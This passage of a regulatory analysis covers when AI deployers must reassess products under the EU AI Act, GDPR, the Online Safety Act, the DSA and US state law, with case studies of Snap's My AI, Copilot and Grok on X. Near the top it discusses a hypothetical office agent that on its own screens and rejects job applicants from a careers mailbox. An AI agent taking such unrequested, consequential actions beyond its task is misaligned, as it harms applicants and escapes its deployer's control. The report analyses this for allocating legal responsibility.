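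Article 25(1)(c) fits these events badly because it requires a person or organisation to have changed the intended purpose. The agent cannot be that party, since it has no legal personality. The provider may never have mentioned recruitment. The manager asked for what many employers would consider clerical work, and the company approved a general assistant. CERRE concludes that the rule is not well suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a deployment decision.

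Under the Commission's draft, an agent's linked actions would be assessed as a whole, so a provider could not split the work into opening emails, extracting data and sorting files, and claim that each step was merely procedural. But this applies only if the steps together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", and nobody intended one in the case of the careers mailbox.

CERRE asks the Commission to clarify how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in whose systems it acts. One option is to hold the provider responsible, because it gave the agent its autonomy and is best placed to make the agent stop and ask before evaluating people. Paragraph 12 lends some support to this option for agents sold for all kinds of work, since a broadly capable agent with access to company mail will foreseeably come across job applications. However, this approach could make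 nearly every workplace agent high-risk, including those used only to book meeting rooms.

The other candidate is the deployer, which connected the careers mailbox, set the permissions and benefited from the work. The provider may not have known that the mailbox existed. But a full conformity assessment seems out of proportion to one badly worded request, and the rejections may already have gone out by the time the deployer discovers what happened.

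Dividing responsibility by control would be more sensible than either extreme. The provider would be responsible for how the agent behaves when a task touches on decisions about people, and for telling customers what the agent may do without instructions. The deployer would be responsible for the data and permissions it gives the agent, and for anything it knowingly allows to continue. The Act does not clearly set out this division. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to do so. Until they appear, a deployer can avoid much of the uncertainty by keeping agents out of careers mailboxes, student records and similar sources unless it has decided to use them there.

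### Why more tools do not make the deployer a model provider

A company that connects a mailbox or a database to an assistant changes the system but not the model's parameters. If it also changes the system's purpose, it may become the provider of a high-risk system. It does not become the provider of the underlying general-purpose model, who has separate duties, such as preparing technical documentation about the model and a summary of its training data.

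Even a company that trains the model further will rarely reach the Commission's indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used for the original training. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), a customer retraining the whole model would need roughly 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A few thousand company documents contain far fewer. According to CERRE, a company that did cross the threshold could still avoid a model provider's obligations if it used the modified model only internally. That use must not be essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights, and the model must not pose systemic risk.

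### Voice and video functions that infer emotions

The ban on emotion recognition has applied since 2 February 2025, along with the Act's other original prohibitions, and the 2026 postponement did not affect it. Under Article 5(1)(f), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, nobody may sell or use AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except with systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban on use applies whatever the provider intended, so an employer can break it by using a voice assistant sold for taking notes to infer employees' emotions.

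The Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that work from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the Commission interprets the ban in the same way in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. The ban therefore does not cover an assistant that labels a typed message "frustrated". If the supplier adds voice and the assistant starts to judge frustration from an employee's tone, the employer is probably using a prohibited system, even though the manager sees the same label.

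Transcribing speech is not emotion recognition. Under Recital 18 of the Act, neither is detecting an obvious expression or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that warns a driver who is falling asleep is not emotion recognition. The medical and safety exception is narrow, and in the Commission's view it does not cover general monitoring of stress at work.

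Whether emotion recognition is prohibited depends on where it is used and whose emotions it analyses. The Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace, so an employer cannot use a video interview tool to judge whether an applicant is enthusiastic. The guidelines allow a call centre to detect anger in its customers' voices, but that use is high-risk under Annex III, and the customers must be notified. A new function that analyses whole calls could easily cover both the customer and the employee, so the call centre needs to confirm that the function can exclude the employee's voice before turning it on.

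Suppliers might not use the word "emotion" in their release notes. An "engagement" or "sentiment" score for a meeting could come from the words in the transcript or from participants' faces and voices. The administrator should ask the supplier which it is, and leave the function off until the supplier answers.

### The prohibitions added in 2026

The European Union added two prohibitions on sexual material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines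 it. This second prohibition has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which can protect, for example, police investigations and safety testing.

For providers, this prohibition can depend on what a system is able to do, in a way that Article 6 does not. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material. Nor may it sell one whose design, capabilities or functions make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general assistant that gains image generation can therefore become unlawful to sell because its filters are too weak. Weakening the filters later could have the same effect, even with no new function.

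The rule for deployers is narrower. Article 5(1a) prohibits use only if the deployer's purpose is to create or alter such material. According to the recitals, this includes bypassing a system's safeguards or misusing a system made for lawful purposes. It does not include accidental output or lawful use of a system whose provider failed to install proper safeguards, so an employer may keep making product pictures with such a system. The employer should still expect the provider to restrict or withdraw the function at short notice.

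The prohibitions in Article 5 do not clearly settle whether a company is responsible when an employee uses its assistant to make a sexual image of a colleague. If the employee acted alone and against the company's rules, the company has not used the system for that purpose and so probably has not broken Article 5, though the employee may have committed a crime under national law. If the company learns of such images and leaves the function available to the same person, it will find it harder to argue that the next image was the employee's use of the system and not its own.

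## When must a deployer review its data protection assessment?

A deployer must review its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a change to an AI product alters the risk to the people whose data it processes, whether the deployer or its supplier made the change. If the deployer never wrote a DPIA because the product seemed harmless, it must then reconsider whether it needs one.

Under Article 35(11) of the GDPR, an organisation must check, where necessary, that it still processes data as its assessment describes. It must do this at least when there is "a change of the risk represented by processing operations". The UK's version of the law has the same rule. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers products in every tier of the AI Act. The AI Act's own duties for deployers of high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so for now data protection law is the most developed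 source of a duty to reassess in Europe.

### Why the duty falls on the deployer

The GDPR gives this duty to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A company that licenses an AI assistant for its staff is usually the controller, and the supplier is its processor, which handles data on the company's instructions. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template for public bodies, but the customer remains responsible for the assessment because it concerns the customer's own use of Copilot.

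*Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a chapter of EU training material on AI and data protection, contrasts the AI Act's fixed risk categories with the GDPR, which requires the controller to judge risk in context and keep doing so after deployment. In one of its examples, an error rate acceptable for a thousand inferences a day becomes unacceptable for a million. Heavier use can therefore require a review even if the software stays the same.

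On a literal reading of Article 35(11), the deployer must compare its assessment with how it actually processes data. The company with the text assistant must correct its statement that text disappears when a conversation ends, then assess how storing the text affects the risk. A modest improvement in summaries would normally need only a dated note that someone reviewed the change.

Article 35(1) requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk, but completing one in time can be impossible if a supplier turns a function on by default. The safest response is to turn the function off, assess it, and turn it on again if the assessment allows. There is no exemption for changes the controller failed to notice, although a regulator would presumably be more lenient if the supplier had not announced the change than if it had sent administrators a notice that nobody read.

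A company that decided in the spring that it didn't need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) may well need one by the autumn. EU regulators' 2017 guidelines list nine warning signs and treat any two as normally enough to require a DPIA. An assistant that searches staff mailboxes has two of them, because it uses innovative technology and handles the data of employees, who count as vulnerable since they can't easily refuse their employer.

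### Which parts of the assessment go out of date

Article 35(7) requires a DPIA to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. New functions affect some of these parts more than others.

| Part of the DPIA | Memory | Tools | Voice and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Personalising later answers | Acting for the user as well as informing her | Often unchanged, unless the supplier analyses tone or faces |
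| Categories of data | Summaries and inferred facts | Anything in the connected mailbox or folder | Voices, faces and bystanders |
| Retention | A period separate from that of the chats | Copies in drafts, logs and other systems | Recordings as well as transcripts |
| Recipients | Often unchanged | The operator of each connected service | Sometimes a separate speech or image supplier |
| Necessity | Whether the task needs a record of earlier ones | Whether narrower access would be enough | Whether text would be enough |
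| Safeguards | Ways to view and delete memories | Permissions and approval before actions | Agreement of the people recorded, limits on uploads |

Tools can raise the risk even if the company collects no new data. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note for Dutch municipalities, warns that many organisations don't restrict access to their files properly and that Copilot can then reach documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, that nobody meant to share. The permissions may have been too broad for years, but few people would have searched thousands of folders for a colleague's sick note, whereas one question to Copilot might be enough to find it. The note also tells municipalities to limit unnecessary storage of prompts and answers, especially as it was unclear how long Microsoft kept them.

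A change of recipients is usually easier to handle. When Anthropic became a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 in January 2026, a DPIA that listed data recipients needed another entry and a new data flow diagram. *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026), a consultant's post, estimates that updating an existing DPIA this way takes half a day to a day. That seems realistic for a company whose data stays in the same region, but too low for one that must now assess a transfer outside the EU.

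Deployers are probably most likely to skip the necessity part of the assessment, because the supplier has already built the function and included it in the price. They still have to assess whether they need it for their own purpose. A translation team can do its work without an assistant that remembers every document it has translated, so a deployer would struggle to justify leaving memory on for that team.

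### When a new function is a new purpose

A function adds a new purpose if it uses people's data for something the data was not used for before. An employee who asks the assistant to find a supplier's last message in her mailbox is using her email as she always has. If her manager asks the assistant which team members have been uncooperative this month, he is using the same messages to evaluate staff, which is a new purpose even though both requests use the same search function.

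Memory falls somewhere between the two. Keeping a conversation so that the assistant can tailor later answers is a different aim from answering today's question, but when the memory is only that someone prefers short minutes, the two are closely related. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what a controller has to consider when it wants to reuse data for another purpose without consent or a specific legal basis:

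- the link between the old and new purposes
- the context in which it collected the data
- how sensitive the data are
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- the safeguards.

The team evaluation would do badly on most of these, because the people who wrote the emails did not expect it and it could affect their careers.

A purpose such as "helping staff with their work" is a poor entry in a DPIA because it would cover almost anything a supplier might add. A better entry would be the list of approved tasks that helps a deployer classify an assistant under the AI Act.

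### When to consult the regulator

Under Article 36, the controller must consult the regulator before processing data for a new function or purpose only if its DPIA indicates a high risk that its measures don't bring down. The EU version of the article gives the regulator up to eight weeks to reply in writing, which it can extend by six. The deployer would have to keep the function off in the meantime.

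Consultation should be rare for an ordinary office assistant. If the company can't reduce the risk of giving an agent access to its HR mailbox, for example, it can leave that mailbox disconnected. Consultation is more likely when an agent performs a function that the organisation considers essential and can't limit, such as handling reports of child abuse.

### Snapchat's My AI

The most detailed regulatory case about a licensed model in a live product concerns My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Snap built it on OpenAI's technology through the API, much as the company in the earlier example built its helpdesk chatbot. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023, according to Finextra's *ICO issues enforcement notice to Snap Inc over AI chatbot failings*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated whether Snap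 had assessed the risks properly. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) lists five versions of Snap's DPIA:

| Version | Date | Events around it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Snap launched My AI to paying subscribers three days later |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | All UK users got access on 19 April |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The ICO formally demanded every version on the same day |
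| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | Snap sent it to the ICO on the same day |
| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | The ICO had issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October |

Snap had first declined an informal request for the DPIA, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. Under the law, a controller should keep its DPIA up to date, but it also needs to be able to produce the version it is relying on. Snap later explained that its detailed risk assessments were in separate internal documents linked from the DPIA.

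In the preliminary notice, the ICO provisionally found gaps in all four required parts of Snap's DPIA. Snap had not explained clearly how it used conversations for advertising or how long it kept each category of data. It had not considered whether people would tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box. In the early versions, Snap didn't properly assess the risks of advertising to users aged 13 to 17 or of processing sensitive data on a large scale. It also stated that its policies almost eliminated the risk of someone tracking conversations, without explaining the policies. The ICO proposed to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had a compliant DPIA.

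One of the gaps concerned a warning not to share confidential or sensitive information. The first three versions of the assessment relied on this warning, which people saw when they first used My AI. Snap then moved it to a support page. The fourth version recorded the move but didn't explain it, despite evidence that users were sharing sensitive data. Snap had weakened one of the measures on which its risk ratings depended, even though My AI had gained no new function.

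The fifth version was far more thorough. It described each step that followed when a user sent text or an image, and which data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertising. It gave retention periods, such as 180 days for the metadata attached to each query. For each of seven general risks, it gave the likelihood, the severity, the measures taken and the remaining risk, along with alternatives Snap had rejected. Snap also assessed the risks to teenagers separately, against the 15 principles of the ICO's children's code.

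All four early versions of Snap's DPIA recorded a high remaining risk for teenagers and marked it "accepted", which should have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap said that it had concluded the risk was medium and had copied the mistake from version to version, and a senior executive confirmed this in a signed statement. The ICO accepted the explanation but noted that Snap had missed the error in four rounds of a process it called rigorous. Anyone who updates a DPIA by editing the previous version can repeat an error in the same way.

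The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 because the fifth version of Snap's DPIA complied with Article 35 and there were no grounds for an enforcement notice. It also concluded that Snap Inc. was the sole controller and treated OpenAI as Snap's processor, so using OpenAI's model did not shift the controller's responsibility to OpenAI. The decision is also a useful guide to how much detail a DPIA needs, because the ICO contrasted the reasoning in the fifth version with the "single-word, unexplained conclusions" in the earlier ones. It considered that Snap could not assess the risks without adequately considering retention.

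The ICO found the DPIA compliant only "as of 22 November 2023" and made no final finding that the earlier versions had broken the law. It also did not decide whether Snap's retention periods and legal bases were lawful, or whether Snap's views about users' behaviour were reasonable. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the ICO was still scrutinising My AI under other parts of the law.

The case also gives little guidance on Article 35(11), because the ICO made no finding on it. My AI gained the ability to receive voice notes during the six months between the fourth and fifth versions of the DPIA. The ICO did not establish exactly when, or consider whether Snap should have reviewed the DPIA before adding voice. The fifth version also covered "Memories", summaries of earlier conversations that Snap sent to OpenAI with new queries. Snap had to describe both functions for the DPIA to be complete,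 but the ICO did not decide how soon after such a change a review is due.

Under a High Court standard that the ICO quoted, a controller must use reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry, and it fails if it proceeds on a footing that is "demonstrably false". An employer that still relies on a DPIA describing an assistant without memory, months after its administrator received the notice about memory, would have trouble meeting that standard. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), issued with the decision, the ICO told companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

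### Repeated assessments of Copilot in the Netherlands

Dutch public bodies have assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot at least three times since 2024, and their advice has changed as Microsoft changed the product. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, leads this work with SLM, the office that manages central government's largest software suppliers.

They published their first assessment in December 2024. The trade magazine Computable reported that SURF's version found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. SURF advised against using Copilot but promised to withdraw that advice if Microsoft dealt with the high risks. SLM's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025) similarly concluded that central government organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law, though talks with Microsoft from January 2025 might change that.

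The second assessment came in September 2025. SURF no longer advised against all use and told institutions to weigh the risks for each type of use, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the work for SURF, lists two medium and nine low risks in *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). The medium risks were that Copilot's answers could contain inaccurate or incomplete personal data and that Microsoft kept pseudonymised metadata about use of the product for 18 months.

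Most of the low ratings applied only if institutions took the recommended measures, which included blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, writing clear policies and monitoring the quality of work done with Copilot. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data. A university that read only the headline and enabled every feature could have faced higher risks than the published assessment described.

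A new safeguard could also count against the product. Microsoft had added a filter to stop Copilot from judging employees on the basis of workplace communications, which addresses the case of the manager who asks about uncooperative staff. But a filter can also leave out information that belongs in an answer. Privacy Company kept the two ratings at medium partly because it lacked enough information about the filters and options to adjust or disable them.

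SURF planned to review its assessment after six months and warned that the medium risks could return to high if Microsoft did too little. The result came on 27 May 2026, about eight months later. Kimmijser (2026) gives Microsoft's account in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reporting that the advice had not changed and the same two medium risks remained. Microsoft presents this as confirmation that public bodies can use Copilot responsibly. It maintains that its 18-month limit complies with the GDPR and that users are responsible for checking answers.

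Copilot kept changing after that assessment. Empowering.Cloud's *Microsoft 365 Compliance Digest* (2026), a vendor's list of changes, gives 2 June as the deployment date for Microsoft Scout, an "always-on personal agent". Visser (2026) reported in *Kort* in late September that Copilot was becoming an assistant that carries out tasks. An organisation that enables these functions needs to check whether the May assessment covers them, because an inaccurate answer carries different risks when an agent acts on it before anyone has read it.

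Several Dutch institutions have decided that the remaining risks are manageable. Kuipers (2026), in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*, reported in September that the University of Twente was starting a pilot with 250 employees. The university's chief information security officer pointed out that the assessment had been thorough and that many staff were already using AI tools the university did not provide. The second argument has some force, because refusing a product can push people towards one that nobody has assessed. A pilot also limits the number of people affected while the university learns how staff use Copilot.

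The shared assessment does not replace the university's own. SURF's *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* describes its DPIAs as advice and leaves institutions ultimately responsible. Microsoft takes the same view of the Dutch work, which de Ranitz describes in *Microsoft Update* as support for each body's own assessment. SURF can test what data Copilot sends to Microsoft far better than a single university could, but only the university knows whether its student counsellors use Copilot to write up their notes.

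Thorough assessments take a long time. Presentation slides from SURF describe 18-month projects as no exception, and by then a supplier may have released several new functions. A smaller update can be much faster. The Danish government's DPIA of Copilot, Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), went from version 1.0 on 1 December 2025 to version 2.0 on 23 February 2026, with updated content and annexes. Although it is 245 pages long, its owners could revise it in twelve weeks because they had a recent version to start from.

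### Guidance on agents and memory

Regulators have mostly addressed agents through reports and warnings so far. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, which is not formal guidance, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. It identified risks including purposes defined so broadly that they allow open-ended tasks, and agents that process more personal data than a task needs. Both risks apply to an office agent that is connected to a whole mailbox but only needs the calendar.

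In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned people and organisations not to use OpenClaw or similar experimental agents on systems that hold sensitive data. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can control a user's computer and accounts. For employers, the warning also applies to agents that staff install themselves, which a data protection impact assessment of the company's licensed products would not cover.

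At EU level, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published an expert's report on privacy risks in large language models in April 2025. The report treats stored memory as part of how an agent works and applies its method to an assistant that manages travel and calendars. It is not the Board's official position. It gives deployers a reasonable list of risks to check, but they still have to decide for themselves when a new function calls for a review.

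Public bodies' own assessments suggest how deployers might divide the work. The ICO's draft *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (Yacomine, 2024) concentrates on what Copilot adds to a Microsoft 365 service that the ICO had already assessed. Deployers can treat memory or an agent the same way, as an addition to an existing assessment. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* advises health organisations that risk varies with the use and that they may want separate DPIAs for specific uses. A hospital might keep one assessment for drafting meeting notes and another for summarising patient letters, so that it could update the second for a new function without reopening the first.

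### Updating a fundamental rights impact assessment

From December 2027, some deployers will have to keep a second assessment up to date. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most Annex III high-risk systems. The requirement also covers companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses a recruiting tool normally doesn't need this assessment, though it will usually need a DPIA.

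The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the risks of harm to them, human oversight, and what happens if the harm occurs. Under Article 27(2), if the deployer considers during use that any of this has changed or is out of date, it must take the necessary steps to update the information.

Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires a deployer to review its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when the risk changes, but a fundamental rights assessment may need updating even if the risk stays the same. Suppose a city uses a high-risk system to help decide who qualifies for housing benefit, and starts running it daily instead of monthly. The city has to update its fundamental rights assessment because the frequency of use has changed, but it has to review the DPIA only if the risk has changed too. If the supplier then adds a function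 that reads photographs of applicants' homes, the city should update both assessments, because the photographs are new personal data and misreading them could lead the city to wrongly refuse someone the benefit.

Article 27(4) limits the duplication by letting the fundamental rights assessment complement a DPIA that already meets some of the same requirements. The city could describe the photographs once and add the effects on housing and equal treatment that its DPIA did not cover. The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results of the first assessment, but Article 27 does not make clear whether it must do so again after an update.

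Fundamental rights assessments may be difficult to carry out for general-purpose products. SLM started one for Copilot to gain experience with the method, although it did not consider the assessment mandatory. It paused because the method was poorly suited to a general-purpose system, and decided to look for additional methods and seek guidance from the Commission and the Dutch regulator. Article 27 requires deployers to assess who will be affected and how, which is difficult for an assistant with access to a ministry's documents because the answer depends on what each civil servant asks it to do.

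## Which other laws require a new assessment when an AI function changes?

Laws on online platforms, consumer privacy and government decisions can also require a new assessment when an AI function changes. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 and the EU's Digital Services Act require one before certain changes. California's privacy regulations allow up to 45 days after a change, and US federal agencies mostly reassess on a schedule they set themselves. Several laws combine these timing rules.

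The timing of an assessment matters most when the supplier makes the change. For example, a hypothetical model railway shop runs a public forum for its customers, which includes a licensed image tool that draws imaginary locomotives. On 1 March, without notice, the tool's supplier adds the ability to edit photographs of real people. If the shop had to assess the change beforehand, it could not have met the deadline, because it didn't know the change was coming. If it has 45 days, it has until 15 April, which is enough provided somebody notices the change in March. If it reviews the forum every February, the new function could run for almost a year before the next review.

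### Duties to assess before a change

The Online Safety Act covers search services and services where users can encounter each other's posts, images or messages. It exempts internal services that a business runs for its staff, but it applies to the railway forum. Section 9 requires the provider of such a service to assess the risk of illegal content, take appropriate steps to keep that assessment up to date, and carry out a further assessment before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation".

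The word "making" is hard to apply to the shop, which made no change on 1 March. The Act also requires the further assessment to cover the impacts of the "proposed change", and the shop proposed nothing. If the supplier had given the shop two weeks' notice of the function and a setting to refuse it, leaving the function on would look much more like the shop's own decision about its service, and the shop should then have assessed the risk first.

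A provider must keep its assessment up to date regardless of who made the change. Ofcom, the UK's media and online safety regulator, expects providers to review their assessments every year and to name a person responsible for doing so (*Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles*, 2026). They can also review one part of a service outside the annual cycle, for example when a new function arrives. The shop should therefore reassess the forum once it learns about photo editing, although section 9 does not specify a number of days.

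According to Ofcom's guidance, a decision to change an existing safety measure could also be a significant change. A provider must also consider unintended uses of its service, so the shop would have to consider that somebody might use the tool to undress a person in a photograph, as well as what people do with pictures of trains.

The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. "Critical" is a higher threshold than the UK's "significant", so an ordinary improvement to a chatbot would not meet it.

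A platform deploys a function when it offers that function to its users, even if another company built it. The rule therefore works when a platform deliberately adds a licensed tool, but it works badly when the supplier later extends that tool without telling the platform, which then can't assess the change in advance. The fallback is then the annual assessment.

### Grok's image editing on X

The most important test of both laws concerns xAI's chatbot Grok and the social network X. X has deployed Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that embedding Grok in X gave its image functions a much wider audience than the separate chatbot had.

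In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people by writing a short request. People used it to undress women and children in the images and put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample, counting sexualised images that appeared to show children. The figure is better read as an estimate than as a minimum, and the number of images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material may differ.

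Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain what it was doing to protect users. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation, partly into whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. Three days later, Ofcom reported that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

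The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the systemic risks from Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also investigating whether X completed a special risk assessment and sent the Commission a report on it before deploying functions with a critical impact on its risk profile. A platform could meet one of these duties and still breach the other, for instance by sending a report on time that misjudged the danger.

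Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports under the Act and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Her findings are strong evidence against X's annual assessments, but they don't show whether X sent the Commission a separate report on Grok. The case also exposes a weakness in any duty to self-assess, because the platform decides what counts as part of its service.

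Outsiders can check even less under UK law. Ofcom said in a February 2026 freedom of information response that platforms must complete a risk assessment but need not submit it unless Ofcom formally asks. At that time, Ofcom had not fined X for failing to complete one. Under Ofcom's guidance, services in certain categories must also publish a summary and send Ofcom the record once Ofcom has published its register of those services.

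### Where the investigations stand

Neither regulator had decided by early December 2026 whether X broke the law. Ofcom spent part of February and March testing X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this at once, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

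Ofcom is still investigating whether X met its duty to carry out an assessment before making a significant change. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It planned to publish another update before the end of 2026.

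Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as open on 3 December. She doubts that the EU's new ban on systems that produce such images will achieve more than vigorously enforcing existing rules would.

The case is an imperfect guide for ordinary licensees because X and xAI, the developer of its chatbot, have belonged to the same group since xAI bought X in March 2025. X was able to find out what xAI was about to release, delay it and ask for stronger filters, whereas the railway shop can do none of this. A decision against X would show that a platform must assess functions it could have examined before launch, but it might offer little guidance on a supplier's unannounced changes.

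Ofcom's division of responsibility matters more to licensees. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. The supplier of the railway forum's image tool might be outside the Act for the same reason. The shop would then be the only company required to assess the new function, even though it knows the least about it.

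### New functions that bring a chatbot within the Online Safety Act

Ofcom also explains that a chatbot is exempt from the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot can lose this exemption if its supplier adds a function that breaks any of these conditions.

Suppose the helpdesk chatbot in the earlier example answers customers from a single product manual. If it gains web search, the company could become the provider of a search service. On a literal reading, adding a second database might have the same effect. Adding a gallery where customers can show each other the chatbot's pictures could make the chatbot a user-to-user service.

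Under Ofcom's guidance, by contrast, a provider that changes an existing service so that it comes within the Act has three months to complete its first risk assessment. That deadline is much more practical for a company whose supplier caused the change. But the company still has to recognise that adding search to a chatbot has given it duties on terrorism, fraud and 16 other kinds of illegal content, which few helpdesk managers would think to check.

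### California's 45 days

California's regulations on privacy risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and they protect employees and job applicants as well as customers. A business must assess certain activities before it starts them. These include selling personal data, processing sensitive data and using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. The last category covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a hiring tool may fall outside it if a recruiter properly reviews each application and has the authority to reject the tool's advice.

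Section 7155 of the regulations requires the business to review each assessment at least once every three years. If there is a material change relating to the activity, the business must also update the assessment as soon as feasibly possible, and no later than 45 calendar days after the change. A change is material if it creates new negative impacts, makes known ones more likely or more severe, or makes the safeguards less effective.

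This wording suits supplier updates because it refers to a change relating to the activity, not a change made by the business. For example, if a Californian retailer uses a recruiting tool that rejects some applicants automatically, and the vendor adds video analysis on 1 March, the tool may start to mark people down for their accents. That is a new negative impact, and the retailer has to update its assessment within 45 days, by 15 April. The same deadline would apply if the vendor weakened the tool's check for bias, even without adding any function.

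However, the period runs from the date of the change, not the date the business learns of it. A retailer that discovers the video function on 20 April is already late. For a silent change, a deadline after the event can therefore fail in the same way as a duty to assess beforehand, although it gives somebody much more time to notice. It also means that applicants may be screened for six weeks by a function that nobody at the retailer has assessed.

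Some new functions don't qualify for the 45 days. The regulations require a business to complete a separate assessment before it starts to infer traits such as ability, reliability or performance at work from systematic observation of its employees. If a meeting assistant that only transcribed speech begins to score how engaged each employee is, the business has probably started a new activity. It should turn the scoring off until it has completed the assessment.

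Many companies won't have an assessment to update yet, because the regulations give them until 31 December 2027 to complete the first one for activities that began before 2026 and continued afterwards. A company would be sensible to record suppliers' changes in the meantime, because otherwise its first assessment may describe the product it bought in 2025 instead of the one it now uses.

### What Colorado repealed, and what it kept

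Colorado's AI law of 2024 contained the most explicit American rule on reassessing a modified AI system, but it never took effect. It covered "high-risk" systems used for important decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing. Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days after an intentional and substantial modification became available.

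That deadline would have worked well for supplier updates because it started when the modification became available, regardless of who had made it. But the law defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Adding video analysis to a recruiting tool would very likely have met that definition, but adding memory to a drafting assistant would not have, even if it greatly changed the privacy risks.

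xAI challenged the law in court in 2026. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that a federal magistrate judge then granted a joint motion to stay enforcement while the company prepared to ask for an injunction. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by large majorities, and the governor signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the original was due to apply. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 law will not take effect.

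Colorado's new law drops the annual impact assessments and the general duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's challenge could delay this. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the same date, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains. Compliance policies no longer need to include a Colorado impact assessment within 90 days of an update, because the law that required it has been repealed.

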